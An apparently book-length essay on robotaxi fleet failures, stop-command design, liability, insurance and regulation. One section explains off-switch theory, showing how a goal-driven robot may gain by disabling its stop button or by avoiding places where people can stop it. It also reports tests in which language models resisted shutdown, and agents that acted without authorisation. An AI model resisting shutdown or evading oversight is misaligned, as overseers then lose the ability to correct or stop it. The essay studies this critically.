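More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront on 4 July to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. When they tried to leave, Waymo's taxis got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some people were stuck behind the taxis for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026).

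The number of taxis is uncertain. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) gives around a dozen. A witness quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 in the only parking area for the show. Waymo said "several". Some counts may cover only one part of the park.

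Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. It is unclear whether the taxis also lost their connections.

Some Waymo cars stood in traffic for so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo confirmed this but did not give a number, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). A car with a flat battery cannot leave when the road clears, so someone has to tow it. The tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours.

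At least one of the jams was a repeated error. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets and a line of other Waymos that waited behind it instead of driving around it. The taxis probably all treated the car in front as ordinary traffic that would soon move. The human drivers behind them gradually realised it wouldn't and overtook the taxis one by one. KQED quotes Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, describing the same pattern, in which the other cars in a line "turn into paperweights" if the first one doesn't know what to do.

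The taxis caused only part of the jam. The bridge was closed, and far more people had come by car than the city expected. Uber blamed Waymo in an email to the city's supervisors, and reported that 66 per cent of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure shows how slow the traffic was but not who caused it. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo's cars from the streets during major events, but even he called the stalled taxis only one part of a "stew of bad things".

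### Stopping everything, stopping one area or clearing the road first

An operator who discovers a serious error can order every robot to stop where it is, stop only the robots in one area, or let the robots move out of the way before stopping. For taxis, the choice depends mainly on how dangerous it is to let them drive a little farther.

Suppose an operator has 1,200 taxis in a city and finds an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles. If each taxi drives one more mile to a parking place, the fleet covers 1,200 miles, with about a 1.2 per cent chance of another error. Stopping all the taxis at once would avoid that small risk but could leave hundreds of them in traffic lanes, so they should park first. If an attacker has taken over the steering, however, driving another mile could cause hundreds of crashes, so the taxis should stop immediately.

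More generally, letting a car clear the road does less harm than stopping it at once if:

errors per mile × miles to a parking place × harm per error < harm from one more car stopped in a lane

The right-hand side depends on how many cars stop, because in Vivek and colleagues' model each additional car can form a block with every car already stopped in the next lane. The case for clearing the road first is therefore stronger when an order affects more taxis.

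Stopping taxis in one area makes sense when the cause is local, such as a flood or a fire. It does not help with an error like passing school buses, which can happen wherever there is a school. Somebody also has to draw the boundary in the right place, and taxis outside it must not pile up along its edge. CBS News reports that taxis got stuck in San Francisco on 4 July despite a geofence to manage traffic.

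Immediately stopping the whole fleet can do so much harm that an operator could reasonably require two people to confirm the command. According to one of the disputed accounts of the Wuhan outage, the company's own engineers caused it with such a command. But confirmation takes a few seconds, which an operator may not have during an attack.

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If each of 20 networks carried 5 per cent of a city's connected cars, an attack on one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of breaking the city's streets into disconnected parts. Separate channels would also limit the reach of a mistaken stop command. But an operator that needed to stop every car would have to send the order through 20 channels, any of which might fail.

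Sometimes no order can reach a car, so each car needs a default rule for lost connections. Given the 4 July jam, that rule should probably take the battery into account. A taxi could leave a crowded area while it still has enough charge to wait in traffic for several hours and then drive to a depot.

### Why a goal can work against the stop button

The taxis in these cases stopped too readily. Some AI researchers worry about the opposite problem, a robot that prevents people from stopping it. A robot that plans towards a goal chooses between plans by the score it expects from each, and plans in which someone switches it off halfway usually score badly. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The goal alone can therefore lead a robot to resist being switched off, even if it has no instinct for survival.

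In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot that pursues a goal would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain what would benefit her. Once it has a plan, it can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

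Suppose the warehouse robot plans to stack boxes in front of a door. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the door leads to a disused cupboard, in which case the plan is worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that the door is a fire exit, in which case the plan is worth −20. The manager knows which it is.

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

waiting for a faultless manager = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

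Waiting is worth twice as much, because the manager stops the robot only when the plan is bad. Leaving the switch working therefore serves the robot's own goal.

Real managers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever door it is, then:

waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is one third. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot estimates that it achieves more for her by going ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the conflict remains. They give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

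The robot's confidence matters as much as the manager's reliability:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless manager | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal and its plan learns nothing from the manager's decision. If she allows the plan, the robot has gained nothing by waiting, and if she stops it, the robot treats this as her mistake. The robot therefore has no incentive to keep the switch, and if the manager is even slightly unreliable, it has an incentive to disable the switch.

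Builders cannot solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the facts justify is easier to correct but less useful. It would ask about every box, and a company with a few dozen assistants for thousands of robots could not answer all those questions.

Later models make the result look more fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a robot with the right aims to resist. For example, if the robot can see behind the door and the manager can't, her decision is weaker evidence of what is best for her.

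### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, accepts the mathematics but points out that it assumes the engineers have described the robot's goal correctly, apart from the facts the robot knows it is uncertain about. A stop button is meant for cases where the engineers have described the goal incorrectly.

In the fire-door example, an engineer might enter the value of blocking a fire exit as +20 instead of −20. The robot would then calculate that acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, while waiting for the manager is still worth 8, because she will not let it block a fire exit. It would be as uncertain about the door as before, but its uncertainty would no longer give it a reason to wait. If the number is in the shared software, every robot in the fleet would have the same reason to ignore its manager.

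Carey's own example has a similar sign error in one system out of ten. The human cannot get a positive average result, whatever instructions she gives, because the faulty systems ignore her and occasionally cause a loss of 50, while the most she can gain is 2. If the engineers hard-code the system to obey a stop command, she can get an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if a faulty system can avoid situations where she can press the stop button.

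He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would rather rely on one small part that engineers have checked thoroughly than on a flawless description of everything people value. This is good advice for fleets, whose operators already know from recalls that the main software contains errors.

### Orseau and Armstrong's alternative

The way engineers train a robot may also teach it to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 points on average, less than the robot earns by sorting, so it learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the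 boxes carried in.

Their solution is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's choices with a fixed behaviour, which could be a complete halt or a manoeuvre to a safe state, such as stepping back from a cliff. The robot has to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Some training methods already do this. The common method Q-learning scores an action by the best the robot could do next, so it doesn't matter if a person forces the robot to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, scores an action by what the robot actually did next, so interruptions can distort the result. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change corrects this. They also require that interruptions sometimes fail early in training, because otherwise the robot would never explore some situations.

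This approach does not require the human to be rational or the robot to be uncertain. But it assumes that the goal is correct, and it works only for a robot that plans as if no one will interrupt it. The guarantee does not cover a robot that expects interruptions and can work out how to prevent them. The warning still matters for operators that retrain their software on recordings from the whole fleet. If they score every trip that a person stopped as a failure, the next release may make every robot in the fleet avoid the places where people tend to stop robots.

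### How far the evidence reaches

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that, in tests, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on the wording and position of the instruction.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. The demonstration shows that such behaviour can carry over from a computer to a physical machine, but not how often robots at work would do the same, since the researchers built the situation to test for it.

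Models may resist shutdown in order to finish a task rather than to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of Palisade's earlier tests and found a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once the instructions gave shutdown priority. This is reassuring about that model in that test, but the theory predicts the same motive, and a robot that disables its switch to complete a patrol is no safer than one that does so to survive.

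In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that software agents had done things their operators had not authorised. There appears to be no public record of a physical robot in ordinary service that resisted being stopped so that it could reach its goal. In the documented failures of driverless taxis, the cars made wrong decisions, or stopped unnecessarily or in the wrong place.

### Whether a hardware stop settles the matter

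An engineer could argue that none of this theory matters if the stop circuit is independent, because a relay cuts the power whatever the software has calculated. This is nearly true for a shelf carrier in a warehouse, because the robot has no tools to reach its own relay, it is harmless without power, and people work nearby.

The answer is weaker for a humanoid or a car, which needs working software to reach a safe state. Builders can put that software on a separate computer that the main program cannot write to, and that takes over the brakes or joints when someone presses the button. This computer is close to Carey's small, checked part, but it has to do more than a relay, so more can go wrong.

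A robot can also make a stop button useless without touching the circuit. If its plans score better when it works in an empty aisle, it will choose empty aisles, and nobody will be near enough to press the button. This is Carey's case of a system that avoids situations where a human can stop it, and it requires no intention to deceive. A simple remedy is to let the robot work only where somebody can see and stop it, and to enforce that limit outside the planning software.

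Nobody can press a stop button on each of 4,000 robots by hand, so stopping a fleet requires a network. The operator then has to decide what a robot does when it loses contact. If it carries on, it cannot be stopped remotely until the connection returns, but if it stops, a failure of the mobile network can halt every robot in a city. A compromise is to let each robot continue for a limited time without contact and then go to a safe state. The time limits should vary slightly between robots so that they do not all stop in the same minute.

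Whichever design the maker chooses, its engineers can test the stop function by loading a program that ignores every stop command, running the robot at full speed on a closed track and pressing the stop button. If the robot keeps going, the stop circuit is not independent of the software.

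## Who is responsible and who pays

If a robot fails to stop and injures somebody, an engineer who skipped that test is easy to blame. It is harder to assign blame when the engineers tested everything they could think of, every part worked, and the robot still selected the wrong action. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, but courts and insurers still have to decide who pays.

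### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, its operator is responsible, and if it doesn't, its maker is.
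3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its particular acts.
4. Often nobody can supervise it closely either, because it is too fast, because it has information that a supervisor lacks, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over these acts to be fairly held responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor so long that he misses an important meeting. Another is a pet robot that learns to gallop to save battery power and then runs into a child. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, so it would have to find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

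The first premise comes from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory is also the basis of the tracing condition. The third premise applies less well to today's fleets than to the lift, because most fleet robots run a frozen software release that the maker can test before copying it.

The larger weakness in Matthias's argument is its focus on particular acts. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. For a fleet it is the main point, because a company that puts one release on 4,000 robots has full control over that decision. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical foresight because knowing how 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for harm that they could foresee only statistically. A bus company that stops checking its brakes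 is responsible for the crash that follows, even though it could not predict which bus would crash.

### Sparrow's weapon, and two denials

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled a wish to surrender. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, they do not seem to be to blame. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame the officer who sent it. Sparrow also ruled out blaming the machine, since nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

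Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, also argue against holding the robot responsible, but for a different reason. Roboticists can answer an argument like Sparrow's, which rests on a capacity that robots lack, by promising to build that capacity into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume a robot that has consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because engineers gave it those values, much as a manipulator might implant values in a person.

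Sparrow's argument is least convincing about the officer. If she knew that the weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, she risked their lives when she launched it, whichever target it then picked.

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that blame is only one of several ways to hold someone responsible. People can also demand an explanation or amends, or correct whoever or whatever did the harm, even when nobody deserves blame. Peter Königs (2022) was more cautious. He asked those who believe in gaps to explain exactly when one occurs, which he found surprisingly unclear, and why it would matter. If companies still have to compensate victims and still have reasons to build safe machines, a shortage of people to blame may do little harm.

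Tigard's reply works well when a robot dents a car, but it may not satisfy a family when a robot kills their daughter. They may want someone to be at fault, and an explanation and compensation do not give them that.

### Blame for the nearest human

When an automated system fails, people tend to find someone to blame, but not always the right person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

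On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian about to cross. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

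Vasquez neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a long, uneventful watch, which people are known to do badly. In a fleet without drivers, someone else becomes the crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame when the system fails. If a child had been hurt, the remote assistant in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus would have been an obvious person to blame.

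### After the first incident

Repeated errors weaken the case for a responsibility gap. When the new software release first caused a Waymo car to drive past a stopped school bus, the company's engineers could perhaps say truthfully that they had not foreseen it. Once they had traced the cause, they knew that the other cars had the same fault. They could not predict where the next error would happen, but they knew what kind to expect and could estimate how often it would occur. Anyone who keeps a fleet running with that knowledge has chosen to accept the risk.

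If there is a responsibility gap for fleets, it mainly covers events before the operator could reasonably have recognised the error. For a dangerous error, that may be only the first event. In a large fleet, most of the harm comes after the operator could have recognised the error, so the operator could be responsible for most of it.

An operator can deny that an earlier error gave it notice of a later one by describing each error narrowly. Waymo could call its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area a new error, different from those in Phoenix, even though the cars had again driven into a place where people work on foot. The broader description seems fairer to the people in those lanes, since they had reason to expect Waymo to look for other ways its cars might reach them. But a description can also be too broad. Any error could be called a "bad decision", and one school-bus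 violation would not give Waymo notice that its cars might mishandle floods.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the taxi did from two outside reviews that Cruise commissioned.

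The woman had been crossing against the signal. While she walked across the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. She stopped in the next lane, where the other car struck her. She came back into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. If the taxi had braked at that moment, it would have missed her, but it reacted later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

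The car stopped within two seconds, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote assistants connected to the car while it was still moving. It stopped when it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

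The reviewers found no failed hardware or software, so this is the sort of case Matthias had in mind. Yet people had decided that the car should move off the road after some collisions without waiting for a remote assistant. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged that choice.

Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road after the collision, which its chief executive called an extremely rare "edge case". More than three weeks later, the company calculated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). At those rates, a fleet that drove a million miles in the meantime would have had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of another such collision. Cruise did not know the risk was this small when it let the cars continue.

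When Cruise met its regulators on the morning after the crash, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. According to Fortune (2024), the company intended to play the whole video at these meetings and let it "speak for itself", but the connection failed in some of them, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended at the impact. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that day and out of a second report ten days after the crash, although NHTSA had received the full video by then.

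The outside review attributed the first report to a paralegal working with "little oversight". Koopman points out that internal messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving a draft with the same omission. The paralegal could be an example of what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. On 2 November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The fault had been in releases since October 2021. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

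Three authorities then imposed penalties:

- California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, the legal maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal (2024) gives the calculation). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, along with at least two years of closer oversight.
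- Federal prosecutors charged the company with filing a false record to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted it and agreed to a fine of $500,000, according to U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the agreement within three years.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to tell the authorities and none for the decision to let a car move after hitting somebody. The authorities could easily hold people responsible for withholding information, a familiar human wrong, without deciding who was responsible for what the software did. No court ruled on that question either, because Cruise settled with the injured woman, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

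The fines were small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise's cars never carried passengers without a driver again. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on it. The crash was one reason for that decision, along with cost and competition.

### Liability without blame in Europe and Britain

Lawmakers can close the practical part of the gap by deciding in advance who pays. Under strict liability, a maker has to compensate people hurt by a defective product even if nobody was careless. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone could have predicted the particular act.

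The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed outside a business. "Putting into service" includes first use by the company itself, so the directive also covers a taxi operator that keeps its cars instead of selling them.

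Several of its rules matter for fleets. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product. This defence is unavailable if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. The maker can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at any time while it controlled the product, so after a first incident this defence becomes very hard to use for later ones. Member states that already denied makers this second defence may continue to do so, but any new rule denying it must be limited to specific categories of products, proportionate and in the public interest. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

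The 1985 directive let countries cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive removes this option. Without a cap, more of the cost of a repeated error falls on the maker and its insurers instead of the victims.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not delay. If a hundred driverless taxis blocked a ring road without hurting anybody, the drivers stuck behind them would probably get no compensation under it.

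Britain bases responsibility on who is driving rather than on the product. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its car authorised as self-driving must accept responsibility for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, and a named manager can be liable too. These provisions would have been relevant to Cruise. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

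Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software's maker. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was at fault before she is paid.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no comparable national law on who pays. Victims sue under state law, and juries usually decide. The leading case concerns a semi-autonomous car, a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system.

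On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Its share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

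Florida courts consider a design defective if the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The victims' lawyers pointed out that the car had no limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and no automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

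The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other associations co-signed, asks the appeals court to reverse the verdict. It argues that McGee overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, that none of the three features was customary in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. It also argues that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage companies from offering the first one.

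The point about false alarms is serious. The point about custom is weaker, because General Motors had by then been selling a rival system for over a year that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera. Such a system would not have been available on McGee's road, and a jury would have to decide whether he would have kept his eyes up without it.

The victims' side answered that the driver had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A lawyers' association added that liability gives companies a reason to make better products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to void the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which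 would reduce the total to about $170 million (凤凰网科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

This jury gave two thirds of the blame to the driver, so even if the verdict stands, it will not settle how juries should treat a car with no driver. It does show that a jury can divide responsibility instead of placing all of it on the nearest human.

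Florida law judges a product by what engineers knew when the maker built it. That rule is harder to apply to a robot than to a ladder when the robot's maker replaces its software every few weeks, because a car built in 2024 may be running a program written much later. Later American victims of a repeated error can use the earlier incidents as evidence that the company knew about it, which the first victim could not do.

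### Why repeated errors are hard to insure

A law that makes a company compensate victims helps them only if the company has the money. Insurance normally solves this problem by pooling risk. Many customers each pay a small premium, a few have a loss, and total losses vary little from year to year. Pooling depends on the losses being largely independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 household robots. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $200,000 of damage, so the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $2 million in total. It charges $300 per robot and collects $3 million.

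Now suppose half of each robot's risk comes from a shared cause. A bad update makes a tenth of the robots cause damage at the same time, on average once every 200 years. The expected number of claims is still ten.

| | All errors separate | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Claims in an ordinary year | about 10 ($2 million) | about 5 ($1 million) |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | 19 ($3.8 million) | about 1,005 ($201 million) |

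The insurer can cover its losses in all but the very worst years with premiums and a $1 million reserve if the robots' errors are separate. But if the errors share a cause, it looks highly profitable for decades and then loses 67 years' premiums at once. Competitors who look only at the years before such a loss may undercut its prices.

Taking on more customers lowers the insurer's cost per robot in a bad year only when errors are separate. In that case, doubling its business to 20,000 robots cuts the cost of the worst year in 200 from $380 to $320 per robot. When a bad update can hit a tenth of the robots, that year costs about $20,100 per robot however many the insurer covers, because correlated errors do not average out over more robots.

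Insurers can pass part of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can spread its risk by covering household robot failures alongside unrelated events, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Covering two robot makers spreads the risk much less if both buy their software from the same supplier.

Many product liability policies also limit what insurers pay through a batch clause, which treats all claims from the same defect as one claim. If the policy pays at most $50 million per claim, a bad update that causes $200 million of damage leaves the maker owing $150 million. Alphabet or Amazon could pay that from its own funds, but a start-up would probably go bankrupt, leaving families to cover the rest of the damage to their kitchens.

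The industry has already had a warning from CrowdStrike's faulty update. Parametrix, a company that models such failures, estimated that the update cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of this. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one AI supplier's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

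Those exclusions were aimed mainly at software such as chatbots, but broadly worded ones could also leave the maker of a warehouse or household robot without cover. Cars are better protected because most American states require drivers and operators to carry liability insurance, although the required coverage is often small.

Hijacked fleets are also hard to insure against. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. That year the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million bond whose investors would lose their money if a single cyber event cost Beazley more than $300 million. Bonds like this bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but $45 million is tiny compared with the damage a large fleet could do.

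Insurers have been more open to covering ordinary crashes. Swiss Re's study with Waymo found far fewer claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers. That is a good reason to charge a lower premium based on an average year, but it has little bearing on losses in the worst year. The American insurers' association APCIA, whose members hold nearly 63 per cent of the country's property and casualty market, was among the signatories to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief for Tesla. The brief's complaint about unpredictable awards is understandable from insurers, who have to set premiums in advance.

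An insurer can also reduce losses in the worst year by attaching conditions to its policy. If the maker in the example has to send each update to 100 robots first and wait, a fault that affects a tenth of them causes about ten claims, or $2 million, instead of $200 million. A discount for staged release would then pay for itself if the fault appears during the wait.

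## Public authority over robot fleets

An insurer can make a robot company try each update on a few machines first as a condition of coverage, but people who share a street with the robots have no such power. When Waymo released the update that led its cars to drive past stopped school buses, it changed how the cars behaved in several cities without asking any of those cities. Austin's school district could not make the company keep its cars away from schools at busy times, because a 2017 Texas law bars local authorities from regulating driverless vehicles.

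Cities do not approve the driving habits of people or of robot fleets, but one company can change how its whole fleet drives within a month, which does not happen with human drivers. It therefore matters a great deal who can overrule the company, how quickly, and what everyone else loses when they do.

### Updates that need no permission

California's new rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, give cities little say over who operates on their streets. Under the *Order to Adopt* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company must tell local authorities in writing which roads its vehicles will use, when, and under what operating conditions, but it does not need their agreement. The DMV grants the permit, and robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules do not change, according to the law firm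 Covington in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A company with a permit needs new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, the removal of a restriction (such as one on driving in bad weather), a new vehicle model, or different days or hours. The list does not include new software, and Waymo's school-bus release made none of the seven changes, so a company could deploy a similar release in California today without showing it to the DMV first. The department can immediately suspend a company for deploying functions it did not disclose, but a new method of predicting traffic would probably not count as a new function.

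Requiring approval for every release would close this gap but could delay corrections. The DMV allows itself 30 business days just to say whether an application is complete. If a correction were held up for six weeks, Waymo's cars would enter closed freeway lanes about nine more times at this autumn's rate. A regulator could instead ask for advance notice of each release, a staged release, and approval only for changes to how cars treat school buses, emergency vehicles and roadworks. Operators could still make their cars more cautious at any time.

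### Emergency orders and restrictions

Cities did gain one direct power. Emergency officials can now send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles. The regulation gives the company two minutes to send the order to its fleet. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* overstates this as a duty to leave the area within two minutes. A car stuck in traffic may take far longer to get out.

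Officials must also set up the channel in advance, and a company has up to 30 business days to give them what they need. The duty took effect on 1 July 2026, so a fire chief who applied that day might have waited until mid-August, long after fireworks stranded Waymo's taxis in the Presidio.

The same rules require companies to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo. The rule doesn't say how many staff companies must have to answer calls, so it won't be clear whether they can meet the limit in a blackout until another one happens.

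The DMV itself has much stronger powers. It can cut the size of a fleet, narrow its operating domain, shorten its hours or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may demand a hearing within 21 days, and the restriction stays in place until then. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall.

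California's decision in November to take Waymo off its freeways was a restriction of this kind. The company responded by leaving freeways nationwide. When every car runs the same program, the strictest regulator may influence how cars operate in places where it has no authority.

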